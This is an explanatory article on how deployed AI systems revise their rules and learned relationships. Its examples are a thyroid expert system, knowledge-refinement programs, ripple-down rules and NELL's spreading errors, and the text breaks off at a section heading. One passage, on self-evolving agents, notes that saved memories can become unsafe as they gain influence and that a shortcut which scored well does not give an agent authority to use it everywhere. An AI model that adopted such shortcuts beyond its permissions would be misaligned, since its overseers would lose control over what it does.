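# How deployed AI systems revise their own rules and learned relationships

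## What does it mean for a deployed system to revise its own knowledge?

An AI system is deployed when people begin to rely on it for real work. Many systems then stay the same until the maker releases a new version, but others keep changing. A laboratory program gains a rule after a doctor disputes one of its reports. A bank's fraud detector retrains every few months on new transactions. A language-model agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, writes a note about a mistake and reads it before its next task. Each of these is a revision (or update), which is a lasting change, made after release, to what the system knows or how it decides.

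A deployed system revises its own knowledge when it changes what it has stored, so that the same input can later produce a different output. A chatbot that accepts a correction but loses it when the conversation ends has only responded to its input. "Knowledge" here loosely means the stored material, whether or not the system understands it.

### The thyroid system

Interpreting thyroid blood tests is a small enough task to follow in full, and it has a long history in AI. *An expert system for the interpretation of thyroid assays* (Horn, Compton and colleagues, 1985) described a program for use in a clinical laboratory. An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists. Compton and Jansen later studied how one thyroid system, GARVAN-ES1, was maintained, and judged that expert systems are hard to build and even harder to maintain over a long period.

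The thyroid gland releases thyroxine (T4), which regulates metabolism. The pituitary gland releases thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which prompts the thyroid to make more T4. When T4 falls, TSH rises steeply. In *Interpretation of TSH and T4 for diagnosing minor alterations in thyroid function*, people with a mildly underactive thyroid had 19.6% less T4 than healthy people and 466% more TSH. Guidelines therefore recommend testing TSH first, according to *Biological variation of thyroid stimulating hormone, free triiodothyronine and free thyroxine*. If TSH is outside the reference range, the laboratory also measures free T4, the portion of the hormone not bound to proteins in the blood.

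The two numbers together give a diagnosis. In *Overall, sex-and race/ethnicity-specific prevalence of thyroid dysfunction in US adolescents*, researchers applied these rules to people aged 12 to 18 who took no thyroid medicines:

| If TSH is | and free T4 is | then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| above 5.8 mU/L | normal | subclinical (mild) hypothyroidism |
| above 5.8 mU/L | low | overt hypothyroidism (underactive thyroid) |
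| below 0.6 mU/L | normal | subclinical hyperthyroidism |
| below 0.6 mU/L | high | overt hyperthyroidism (overactive thyroid) |

The same researchers repeated their analysis with a TSH range of 0.4 to 4.5 as a check, so even in rules this simple, people choose the numbers.

Suppose a laboratory runs a program with rules of this kind, which we will call the thyroid system. It can report disease in someone who does not have it (a false positive) or miss a case (a false negative). *Biotin induced biochemical hyperthyroidism* (James, Stalan and Kuzhively, 2023) shows how a false positive could arise. It describes a 64-year-old man with low TSH and high free T4, the pattern in the last row of the table. His doctors started him on anti-thyroid drugs, but his results only looked like hyperthyroidism because he was taking 10,000 micrograms a day of biotin, a vitamin supplement that interferes with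 some laboratory tests. *Interpretation of TSH and T4* shows how a false negative could arise. It reports on monthly samples from 35 people, and 13% of the TSH results from those with a mildly underactive thyroid did not exceed the upper limit. A program given only one of those results would have reported nothing wrong.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. *TSH-CHECK-1 Test* evaluated a rapid test for high TSH (10 or above) on 215 stored blood samples. The test flagged all 108 samples that were truly high, a sensitivity of 100%. It cleared 82 of the other 107, a specificity of 76.6%, and wrongly flagged 25.

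How far to trust a positive result depends on how common the condition is, so neither rate is enough to determine it. Half of the samples in that trial were high, so 108 of the 133 positive results were right. If 1,000 people took the same test and 20 of them had high TSH, it would flag those 20 and about 229 others, so only about one positive result in twelve would be right.

A revision can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. For example, raising the upper TSH limit from 4.5 to 5.8 produces fewer false positives for hypothyroidism but more false negatives. Maintainers therefore need to test even a change to a single number for both kinds of error.

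### Where the knowledge sits

The knowledge in the table above consists of explicit rules. A person can read each rule, see which one produced a given report, and edit it. Explicit relationships can be inspected in the same way. A maintainer or a program can add, weaken or withdraw a link such as "biotin interferes with this TSH test", whether a specialist typed it in or an algorithm inferred it from data.

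A language model doing the same job might instead read a file of notes before each report, including one that warns about biotin. Such notes are persistent artifacts, meaning text or code that an agent writes during one task and reads in later ones. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) test such agents, whose memories, skills (reusable procedures) and workflow rules change while the underlying model stays fixed. A note is as easy to read as a rule, but its effect is harder to predict because the model has to interpret it each time and may overlook it or apply it too widely.

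The third place is the weights, the numerical parameters set during training. A neural network trained on old thyroid reports contains no line about biotin. Retraining changes many parameters at once, and nobody can tell from the new values which conclusions will differ. To find out, one has to run cases through both versions and compare the results.

Real agents mix these forms. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an agent's changeable state as weights, memory, tools and skills, and workflows. All of these except the weights are persistent artifacts. They also point out that a piece of information can move between these stores and gain influence as it does. A remark may be harmless while it is only in the current exchange, unsafe once the agent saves it to memory, and more serious still once it becomes a workflow rule or a skill that can use tools.

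Wherever a system stores its knowledge, either the system or a person can control changes to it. An agent can write to its own memory without review, or it can propose an entry that a person must approve. A human maintainer can also make every change by hand, as maintainers of the early expert systems did. Similarly, a pipeline can retrain a model's weights and release the model automatically, or it can wait for a person's approval. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "self-evolving" for agents whose own operating loop performs the update. Hospital practice tends toward human approval. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for pathology departments, calls for responsible approval of every update, with version control, an audit trail and a plan for rollback to the earlier version.

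### One turn of the revision cycle

The biotin case illustrates the steps of a revision. The thyroid system receives a low TSH and a high free T4 and reports overt hyperthyroidism. Two months later, the patient's results have not changed despite the drugs, which suggests an error. Someone must then diagnose the fault by working out which part of the system failed. In this case, the rule about hormones was sound but the measurement was wrong. A maintainer who missed this might lower the TSH cut-off until the system got this case right, and the system would then miss real disease in other patients.

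The correct diagnosis suggests a candidate, a proposed revision that no one has yet accepted. It might be a condition that makes the system withhold its conclusion when a patient is taking high-dose biotin and request a new sample after he has stopped. The maintainer tests the candidate against the incumbent, the version now running, on held-out cases, which played no part in making or choosing the revision. If the candidate passes, a person or an automated process accepts it, and deployment replaces the incumbent with it. Monitoring then tracks the new version in use. It should count both the false alarms prevented by the biotin condition and the patients with real hyperthyroidism whose treatment the condition delays. The results are evidence for the next round of revision.

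Lin and colleagues give a compact notation for this process. Leaving out a term for randomness, it reads:

m(t) = U(m(t−1), z(t))

Here t counts uses of the system, and m(t) is the stored knowledge after use t. The record z(t) holds what the system observed and did during that use and what feedback came back. The update procedure U takes the old knowledge, m(t−1), and the new record, z(t), and returns the new knowledge, m(t). In the thyroid example, m(t−1) is the four rules, z(t) is the patient's results, the mistaken report and the later discovery about biotin, and m(t) is the four rules with the new condition attached. If the candidate fails its test, U returns the old knowledge, so m(t) equals m(t−1). Lin and colleagues use m only for artifacts, but the formula works equally well when m stands for rules or weights.

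In the formula, each version is built from the one before, so two copies of a system that process the same cases in different orders can end up with different knowledge. The formula also gives U access only to the past. Lin and colleagues hide both future tasks and held-out test results from U, because an update procedure with access to the test would tailor its updates to it.

U also combines steps that are worth separating. Chen and colleagues split it into a mechanism that proposes candidates, a policy that selects among them (with "no change" as one option) and an operation that commits the choice. Selection depends on a score for how useful the candidate seems and a condition for whether the system has the authority to adopt it. A shortcut that raised an agent's success rate yesterday would score well, but that score is not evidence that the agent should have permission to use it everywhere.

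### Locked and adaptive systems

Many deployed systems never revise their own knowledge unaided. A locked system stays fixed after release unless its maker issues a new version, while an adaptive system changes in response to use, either continuously or at intervals. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that locking a medical algorithm keeps harmful updates out but also lets its performance decline as the hospital changes.

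Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes three updating regimes that differ in degree. Under conventional updating, the maker intervenes when users complain or an occasional audit finds a fault. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, but each update is still a separate operation, and the maker gathers data for it as needed. Continuous updating combines monitoring, data collection and retraining in one ongoing loop, to improve the system as well as maintain it.

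A system that updates at intervals can be released as a series of locked versions. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the model for each clinical release, recording the data and software that went into it, and reassessing its performance claims after any retraining or change of threshold. A laboratory that works this way can always establish which version produced a report. Doing so takes far more record-keeping when the system changes every day, and it is harder still when copies learn separately. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters identical findings at two hospitals and gets two different diagnoses from what is nominally the same product, because each copy has trained on local data. He adds that continuous updating may call for stricter regulation in fields such as healthcare.

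### Dataset shift, the main reason to revise

The usual argument for accepting these complications is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. Hatherley sorts the causes into changes in technology (a hospital replaces its records software), population (a neighbourhood grows richer and its illnesses change) and behaviour (a celebrity's diagnosis leads more people to get tested). Feng and colleagues classify shifts by whether the change is in the inputs, the frequency of the outcome, or the relationship between the two.

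The thyroid system is exposed to all of these. *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone and Thyroid Hormones (Triiodothyronine and Thyroxine)*, a review commissioned by the American Thyroid Association, reports that TSH and free T4 results can differ by up to 50% depending on the reagents and equipment. If the laboratory buys a new analyser and keeps the old cut-offs, patients can change category with no change in their health. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, however, found no data shift when two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. It did find one at another hospital after a change in just the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure.

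In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) examined how much performance clinical systems lose when they are left unchanged. He followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release, excluding any whose maker had retrained it or altered its thresholds, so that revisions could not explain a decline. He tracked AUROC and calibration slope. AUROC is the chance that a system ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Calibration slope compares predicted risks with actual frequencies; the ideal is 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme.

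| System | AUROC before release | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC afterwards | Slope before release | Slope, first 6 months | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

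Performance declined in all four systems, though the outpatient system's drop in AUROC is small enough to be chance. In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration worsened before ranking, which is what AUROC measures. A hospital monitoring only AUROC would have noticed the decline late, and staff would meanwhile have acted on wrong risk estimates.

Kopanitsa found that poorer calibration correlated with missing inputs in all four systems, but hardly at all with changes in patient demographics. In the ward and sepsis systems, the missing inputs were often recent vital signs or laboratory values that had not arrived in time. If the missing inputs are the cause, the first repair to try is the data feed, and retraining could be the wrong remedy. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly advises finding the root cause first and treating retraining as one option.

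The evidence comes from a single author at a single organisation, and Kopanitsa himself warns against treating the size of the decline as universal. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two other hospitals and found no significant change in AUROC between years, although calibration shifted for some of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a broader survey by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, but cautions that this figure does not predict how many medical tools will decline. Decline is common enough to justify monitoring every deployed system, but too irregular for makers to rely on scheduled updates alone.

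Updating also does not always restore what a system has lost. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compares a fixed fraud detector with retrained versions over four successive periods, using F1, a score that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct. From the first period to the last, the fixed model's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the best retrained version's fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Fraud also became slightly rarer over that time, which by itself makes a larger share of alarms false, so some of the drop may have been impossible to prevent by revising the model.

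## How does a rule-based system find and repair a faulty rule?

A faulty rule is easier to find than a faulty parameter in a neural network because, for any conclusion, one can list the rules that fired (those whose conditions all held) and the rules that nearly fired. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers built programs that used such lists to repair rules automatically, a task they called knowledge refinement or theory revision.

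*Knowledge Refinement for a Formulation System* (Boswell, 1998) defines the task of a program that repairs rules. The program receives a set of rules and a set of cases with recorded correct answers. It must change the rules to get more of the cases right, ideally all of them, and should prefer small changes to large ones. Nearly all of these programs repeat four steps: they find the rules or conditions that could have caused an error, generate possible repairs, choose one, and write it into the rules.

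### Six thyroid cases

The thyroid system is small enough for a person to work through these steps by hand. It has the four rules given earlier, and it reports no thyroid disorder when none of them fires. The six patients below are invented, and each has had both tests.

| Patient | TSH (mU/L) | Free T4 | Also known | Correct report | System's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | normal | – | no disorder | no disorder |
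| B | 12.0 | low | – | overt hypothyroidism | overt hypothyroidism |
| C | 8.0 | normal | – | subclinical hypothyroidism | subclinical hypothyroidism |
| D | 0.1 | high | – | overt hyperthyroidism | overt hyperthyroidism |
| E | 2.5 | low | in intensive care | no disorder | no disorder |
| F | 1.8 | low | pituitary disease | overt hypothyroidism | **no disorder** |

The system misses patient F, whose damaged pituitary cannot release enough TSH. F's thyroid therefore makes too little T4, but the usual warning, a high TSH, never appears. Patient E has similar numbers because of severe illness, which can temporarily lower T4 in someone whose thyroid is healthy.

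### Assigning blame

Blame assignment means tracing a wrong answer to the rules or conditions that could have produced it. Every rule that contributed to a false positive is suspect. After a false negative, the suspects are the rules that would have given the right answer but did not fire, particularly the conditions that stopped them. For example, only one rule concludes overt hypothyroidism. Patient F met its free T4 condition but not its TSH condition (above 5.8), so the TSH condition is suspect.

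Larger systems are harder to search because the conclusion of one rule can be a condition of another, and the fault may lie several rules back. Many cases may also fail at once, each with its own possible faults. Mooney, in *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement*, describes a series of programs from his group at the University of Texas, and Boswell compares how they choose repairs. FORTE counts how often each condition is identified as a possible fault and tries to repair the most frequently identified first. EITHER works out every possible repair for every failing case, then looks for the smallest set of repairs that fixes them all. That takes a lot of computing, so its successor NEITHER chooses one best repair per case.

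A3, a program from another group, tests a suspect condition by reversing its result and running the rules again. If the answer is now right, a repair at that point could work. The test misses any error that needs two changes at once.

### Four ways to change the rules

Mooney and Shavlik (2021), in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, list four operators, or basic kinds of change:

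- drop a condition from a rule
- add a condition to a rule
- delete a rule
- learn a new rule from a group of cases

Dropping a condition from a rule or learning a new rule makes the system reach a conclusion more often, which can repair a missed diagnosis but can also cause a false alarm. Adding a condition or deleting a rule has the opposite effect, so it can repair a false alarm but can also cause a missed diagnosis.

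The obvious repair for patient F is to drop the suspect condition, which corrects F's report but gives patient E a false diagnosis. The rule becomes "if free T4 is low, conclude overt hypothyroidism", and E's T4 is also low. B's report is still right, and the system gets five of the six cases right, the same number as before the repair.

Boswell notes that some programs check a repair for new false positives before adopting it, while others adopt it and deal with the side effects in a later round. FORTE scores each repair on the whole set of cases. This repair would not raise the score, so FORTE would look for another. It would reject the repair only because patient E is in the set. Without E, the same repair would raise the score from four out of five to five out of five, and the program would accept a rule that misdiagnoses severely ill people with healthy thyroids.

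Learning a new rule works better on these six cases, but several rules would fit them. The shortest is "if the patient has pituitary disease, conclude overt hypothyroidism". It gets all six right but would misdiagnose every pituitary patient whose T4 is normal. No such patient is among the six, so the program has no evidence against the rule.

Preferring small changes therefore does not guarantee a correct repair. Boswell's reason for making conservative changes is to keep the rules acceptable to the people who wrote them. Webb (1993), in *DLGref2*, adds that experts would find it extremely frustrating if a program removed key parts of their work without very good cause.

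### SEEK2 and statistics on each rule

SEEK2, which Ginsberg, Weiss and Politakis described in 1988, chooses its repairs from statistics gathered over all the cases. For each rule, it counts the cases in which the rule would have produced the right answer if it had fired and was closer to firing than any other rule that would have helped. A large count suggests that the rule is too strict. SEEK2 also counts the cases in which the rule fired and the answer would have been right without it, which suggest that the rule is too loose. It compares the two counts to decide whether to loosen or tighten the rule. To find where to loosen a rule, it records which condition was most often missing. It then tries the change, reruns all the cases and keeps the change if the results improve.

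One of the six thyroid cases counts as evidence that the rule for overt hypothyroidism is too strict, and none counts as evidence that it is too loose. The missing condition is the one on TSH. These statistics therefore lead to the repair that harms patient E, and the problem appears only in the rerun. SEEK2 could not then have added a rule for pituitary disease, because it belongs to a group of programs that, as Webb points out, could refine or delete existing rules but not add new ones.

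### FORTE and rules with variables

The thyroid rules mention only one patient at a time. First-order rules contain variables, which can stand for any object, so they can describe relationships, such as "a result for patient X is unreliable if X takes some substance Y and Y interferes with the test". When such a rule fails, the fault is harder to locate. Suppose the rule wrongly fails to fire because the substance it found for X is not recorded as interfering with the test. The stored fact about interference may be wrong, or the first condition may have picked out the wrong substance, even though that condition succeeded.

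FORTE revises rules of this kind. According to Mooney, it first checks which cases the current rules get wrong. For each error, it collects the suspect rules and applies every relevant operator to each of them. It adopts the single revision that gives the highest accuracy on all the training cases, then repeats the process. It stops when the rules fit every case or when no single revision improves accuracy. If it stops for the second reason, errors can remain, because two changes that would improve accuracy together may not improve it separately. FORTE partly avoids this problem by adding a whole chain of linked conditions in one step.

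Mooney's group tested FORTE on programs in Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of first-order rules. Undergraduates handed in their first attempts at three exercises, which they had checked on paper but not yet run. These included 23 different faulty programs, with errors ranging from typing mistakes to complete misunderstandings of recursion (defining a procedure in terms of itself).

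| Exercise | Faulty programs | Training cases | Average time to revise | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a path through a network | 4 | 121 | 87 seconds | all |
| Insert an item into a list | 9 | 35 | 82 seconds | all |
| Sort a list by merging | 10 | 60 | 199 seconds | all |

The test used real faults, which is a strength. But the programs were short and the correct output for any input was beyond dispute, and few medical rule bases have either advantage.

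### Do the repairs hold up on new cases?

Mooney reports a test in which programs revised expert rules for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The original 11 rules had 76 conditions in total and were so strict that they recognised no promoters in a set of 106 DNA sequences. Half the sequences were promoters, so the rules were right exactly half the time. The researchers split the sequences into training and test sets, let each program revise the rules on the training set, and measured accuracy on the test set. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

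With 100 training examples, EITHER raised accuracy from 50% to about 80%. The revision programs also generally beat programs that learned from the examples alone, without expert rules. However, 100 training examples leave only six for testing, so a single run is weak evidence and the result depends on the average across runs. The expert rules were also no more accurate than chance, so the experiment shows more about repairing a bad set of rules than about improving one that people already rely on.

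EITHER did worse than some of its rivals because it could not express rules such as "at least four of these seven conditions", and more data would not have fixed this. Such rules suit promoters, which work if enough chemical bonds form at several possible sites, and it does not matter much which ones. EITHER would have needed a separate rule for each combination. NEITHER later gained the ability to use such rules and produced a simpler set of rules that was about as accurate as the best rivals.

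Webb gave his program DLGref2 the harder task of refining rules learned by C4.5rules, one of the leading rule-learning programs of the time. He randomly split each of ten data sets 100 times, using 45% of the cases to learn the initial rules, 45% to refine them and 10% to test the results. Webb concludes that refinement can significantly increase accuracy in a wide variety of domains. He also compared the refined rules with rules that his own method learned from the second batch alone, to check whether the new data alone explained the improvement. But none of the systems he compared had learned from both batches together, so the experiment does not show that revising old rules works better than starting again with all the data.

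### What automatic refinement takes for granted

Every program described so far treats the recorded answers as correct. An example that Mooney presents as a success also shows the risk in this assumption. His group gave FORTE a correct model of part of the space shuttle's fuel system and simulated readings from a system with a leak. FORTE made the model fit the readings by deleting the rule that fuel leaving the tank equals fuel entering the next section of pipe. An engineer who knows the model is right can tell from the deletion where the leak is. But if a deployed system revised itself this way, it would lose a true rule because of a broken pipe. The same could happen with the biotin patient, whose doctors at first recorded the wrong diagnosis.

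Webb observes that EITHER's method could not handle inaccurate data. DLGref2 has a setting that tolerates some conflict between the rules and the training cases, so one mislabeled case need not force a change. If a rule gives only wrong answers on the training cases, DLGref2 leaves it unchanged, because Webb assumed that the cases do not cover the situation for which the expert wrote it. This protects rules about rare conditions, but also some rules that are wrong.

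These programs were rarely used on systems in daily use. Boswell complained in 1998 that researchers had mostly tested them on toy systems with faults inserted on purpose. He adapted a program called KRUST to a system that the drug company Zeneca used to choose the inactive ingredients of tablets. Zeneca's developers had already corrected the system by hand, so Boswell ran KRUST on older versions to see whether it could reproduce their corrections. It fixed three faults in one of those versions. He also gave it the harder job of updating rules that had been correct until a change in company policy changed the task.

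Mooney and Shavlik, who took part in this research, wrote in 2021 that it never had the lasting impact of some other work from the period. Some of the research moved towards neural networks. Shavlik's program KBANN turned a set of rules into a network and then trained it, which halved the error rate in an early test on finding genes. The trained network was no longer a set of readable rules, so researchers had to develop further methods to extract rules from it.

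### Ripple-down rules

The method that lasted longest in laboratories came from maintaining GARVAN-ES1, the thyroid system that Compton and Jansen studied. Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* gives the system's history. GARVAN-ES1 went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Its maintainers kept developing it while it was in use, and it grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. Whenever a case exposed an error, they stored the case as a "cornerstone case" and used it to test later changes. Because the rules interacted, a change made for one patient could spoil the report for another, and the maintainers could add only about two rules a day.

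Compton and Jansen traced the difficulty to the way experts explain their conclusions. An expert asked about a diagnosis justifies it rather than reporting how she reached it, and her justification depends on which alternative she is arguing against. She might cite a high T4 to show that a patient is not healthy, or the absence of supplements to show that biotin is not the cause. Each answer is adequate in its context, but problems arise when a maintainer turns one into a general rule.

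Ripple-down rules keep each answer in its context. The rules form a tree, and each rule can have two links. If a rule's conditions hold, the system follows the first link to look for exceptions. Otherwise, it follows the second link to an alternative rule. The conclusion comes from the last rule whose conditions held. The top rule is a default that always holds. In the thyroid system, it concludes "no disorder".

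The expert corrects a wrong report by attaching an exception to the old rule, which stays unchanged. The system can reach the exception only by the path that led to the error, so the exception can affect only cases that would otherwise have ended at that rule. The software shows the expert the new case next to the cornerstone cases stored under the rule, and she picks conditions that are true of the new case and false of the stored ones.

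In the worked example, patient F ended at the default rule, as did patients A and E, so the expert compares F with the other two. Unlike A, F has a low T4 and pituitary disease. Unlike E, F has pituitary disease and is not severely ill. The expert adds this exception to the default: "if free T4 is low and the patient has pituitary disease, conclude overt hypothyroidism". Neither A nor E meets both conditions, so their reports stay the same. B, C and D never reach the exception, because other rules have already settled their reports. The system now gets all six cases right. Any wrong report that a doctor has already received for F still needs a separate correction.

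The expert added the condition on T4 because she knows that pituitary disease does not always affect the thyroid. The comparison with stored cases did not require it, since "pituitary disease" alone would also have separated F from A and E. If she had left it out, the software would have accepted the shorter rule, and the mistake would have remained until a pituitary patient with a normal T4 received a wrong report.

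Gaines and Compton show the same freedom to choose conditions in a real case from GARVAN-ES1. The system gave a patient diagnosis 11 when the right one was 15. The rule responsible had one stored case, and the patient in that case differed from the new patient in three recorded items. The expert could have used all three in the exception, which would have made it very narrow, but used only the fact that the new patient was sick.

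Sometimes two patients match on every recorded item and still need different reports. The biotin patient's hormone tests, for example, looked exactly like those of someone with an overactive thyroid. Gaines and Compton note that an expert can add a new item in such cases, such as "takes high-dose biotin". A program that learns from a database with fixed columns cannot add one, however many cases it has.

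### How much evidence does a new rule need?

Gaines and Compton also wrote a program that builds ripple-down rules from labelled cases without an expert. To judge a candidate rule, it calculates the probability that a random selection of the same number of cases would do at least as well. Suppose a share p of all cases has a certain diagnosis, and the rule selects s cases, of which c have it. The probability is

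r = Σ C(s, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ˢ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = c to i = s

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of s. A small r means that luck is an unlikely explanation. The program applies the same kind of test to each condition it considers adding.

Suppose that 5% of patients have hypothyroidism. A rule that selects four patients and is right about all of them has r = 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. A rule that selects only one patient and is right has r = 0.05, so a random pick would do as well one time in twenty. The exception for patient F selects only one patient, so the statistical evidence for it is weak, and a program would have to wait for more patients like F. An expert can add the rule after one case because she knows how the pituitary works.

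### What happened in laboratories

When the maintainers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, they needed about 550 rules, all simpler than the old ones. Gaines and Compton put the new rate at ten rules an hour, up from two a day. Some of that gain may have come from people already knowing the system's correct answers.

A new system called PEIRS tested the method from scratch by adding clinical comments to chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* calls PEIRS the method's major success and reports that it entered routine use with about 200 rules. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments. PEIRS went out of use, for a reason unrelated to its rules, when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases and receive comments back.

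Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells ripple-down software to pathology laboratories, has logged how its customers use it. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) analysed several years of these logs. Experts kept adding rules for years, and they could add them very quickly however large or old the rule base was. This fits the design, since the expert only has to consider the cases under one rule. The logs record what the experts did, but adding rules quickly does not show that wrong reports became rarer. Experts still adding rules after several years may be covering new kinds of cases or still finding old mistakes.

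A drawback of the tree structure is that an exception applies only where the expert attached it. Biotin can falsely trigger both the rule for overt hyperthyroidism and the rule for the subclinical form, so the expert has to attach the biotin exception to both. The same piece of knowledge can end up in many places, and if it later proves wrong, someone has to find every copy.

Ripple-down rules depend less on a representative set of cases than the automatic programs do, because the cases arrive one by one in normal use. They depend much more on the expert, who has to be available, notice the wrong report and correct it properly. An error that nobody notices never leads to an exception.

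Both approaches survive today, ripple-down rules more visibly. Pacific Knowledge Systems built a commercial product on them, and Weka, a free collection of machine-learning software, includes a version that learns such rules from data. *Paul Compton's home page* lists text processing, conversational agents and combinations with machine learning among current research aims. One aim is a ripple-down system that can detect when a case lies outside its competence, so that the case would go to an expert without anyone first having to notice a wrong report.

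## How does a system revise the relationships it has learned?

A laboratory can manage rules one at a time because an expert writes each one. A system that gathers relationships from text may add thousands in a day, and many of them depend on others. If "drug A interacts with drug B" turns out to be false, every warning derived from it becomes doubtful.

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010, faced this problem on a large scale. It ran day and night, collecting statements from web pages and retraining itself on them. Its designers called the stored statements beliefs, meaning only that the system treated them as true.

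### How NELL learned

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe the first version. People supplied 123 categories, such as "city", and 55 relations, such as "athlete plays for team", with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components then proposed more:

- one learned phrases that surround known examples, such as "mayor of X"
- one searched lists and tables on web pages
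- one judged a name by its form (a name ending in "peak" is probably a mountain)
- one learned rules that derive new relationships from stored ones

Each component of NELL assigned a probability to every statement it proposed. For the phrase learner this was 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of learned phrases that had found the statement. One phrase gave 0.5, two gave 0.75 and four gave about 0.94. NELL accepted a statement if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with lower probabilities.

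NELL's components used constraints between the categories to check one another. Nothing could be both a city and a person, so every known city was a counterexample for "person". The relation "plays for" could only link an athlete to a team. These constraints let NELL reject many bad candidates that no human had labelled.

The learned rules made relationships more dependent on one another. One rule, with a probability of 0.90, was that an athlete is in a league if he plays for a team in that league. If he moves to a team in another league, both relationships have to change. People spent a few minutes screening new rules after every ten rounds of learning and approved 92% of them. They rejected one that classified certain media blogs as New York newspapers.

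### How its mistakes spread

After 67 days, NELL had stored 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked 100 from each third of the run.

| Rounds | Beliefs added | Correct in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Overall, about 74% of the beliefs were correct. Samples of 100 can be off by up to about ten points, far too little to explain the decline. Accuracy varied greatly by subject. All the sampled beliefs about which coach works for which team were correct, while accuracy on card games fell from 40% to zero, largely because of casino spam.

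Carlson and colleagues attribute the decline to NELL learning the easiest facts first and to mistakes that led to further mistakes. For example, NELL correctly stored "cookies" as a baked good. The phrase learner then found the word in text about web browsers and picked up the phrase "X are enabled in", which led it to propose "persistent cookies" as another baked good. The component that classified names by their form gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies", so NELL accepted the proposal. Agreement between components is good evidence only if they make different mistakes, but here both misclassified "persistent cookies" because of the same word.

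*NELL*, a profile of the Carnegie Mellon project, describes how the entry "internet cookies" set off a chain of errors among the entries for baked goods. The team began spending a few minutes every two weeks correcting such errors.

The first version of NELL could not correct its mistakes, because it never removed a belief it had accepted. It also rejected any candidate belief that an existing one excluded, so an early mistake could block a correct belief. For example, once NELL had classified "persistent cookies" as a baked good, it could not accept the phrase into any category that excluded baked goods.

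Later versions of NELL could drop beliefs. In each round, a change affected only the beliefs directly linked to it, so its consequences took several rounds to spread. By July 2017, NELL had about 117 million beliefs, about 3% of them held with high confidence, and tests showed that its reading had become more accurate over the years. However, its constraints could still detect only contradictions, so they missed false beliefs that agreed with one another.

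### The logic of changing one's mind

Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies how to add a statement that contradicts what is already stored. In 1985, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out its best-known requirements. Roughly, a revision should accept the new information, keep all the stored information consistent and give up as little as possible. The first version of NELL failed to accept new information, as the first of these requires, whenever it rejected a true candidate because of a false belief.

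These requirements often leave several revisions open. Suppose a laboratory's system has stored three sentences:

1. Ms Hart takes biotin.
2. The laboratory uses a TSH test that biotin distorts.
3. If a patient takes biotin and the laboratory uses such a test, her TSH result is wrong.

The three sentences imply that Ms Hart's result is wrong. A second laboratory then confirms the result with a method that biotin cannot affect. The system must now accept the result, so the three sentences cannot all be true. Dropping any one of them restores consistency. Ms Hart may have stopped taking biotin, the laboratory may have changed its test, or small doses may not affect the test. Logic alone does not favour any of these explanations, but the choice matters because dropping the first sentence affects only Ms Hart, while dropping the second affects every patient who takes biotin.

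A system needs a ranking, which logicians call entrenchment, to choose which sentences to give up first. FORTE had no such ranking when it deleted a true rule about fuel flow to account for a leaking pipe. An engineer would have given up the assumption that the pipe was intact.

A system also has to distinguish between correcting an old belief and recording a change in the world. Suppose a nurse records that Ms Hart does not take biotin, which can make TSH results falsely low, but an earlier entry says she does. If she never took it, a low TSH result from last month was probably real and needs attention. If she stopped yesterday, last month's result is still suspect.

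The difference also affects conclusions about the present. Suppose Ms Hart's chart records that she takes either drug A or drug B. If her doctor establishes that the drug in the chart was never A, it must be B. If the doctor learns only that she is not taking A today, the doctor can't conclude that she takes B, because she may have been taking A until yesterday.

NELL's first version had no way to represent time. The judges therefore counted a statement as correct if it had ever been true, such as one that named a former coach as a team's current coach. The share of statements that were still true was lower than the reported 74%.

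### Dependency records

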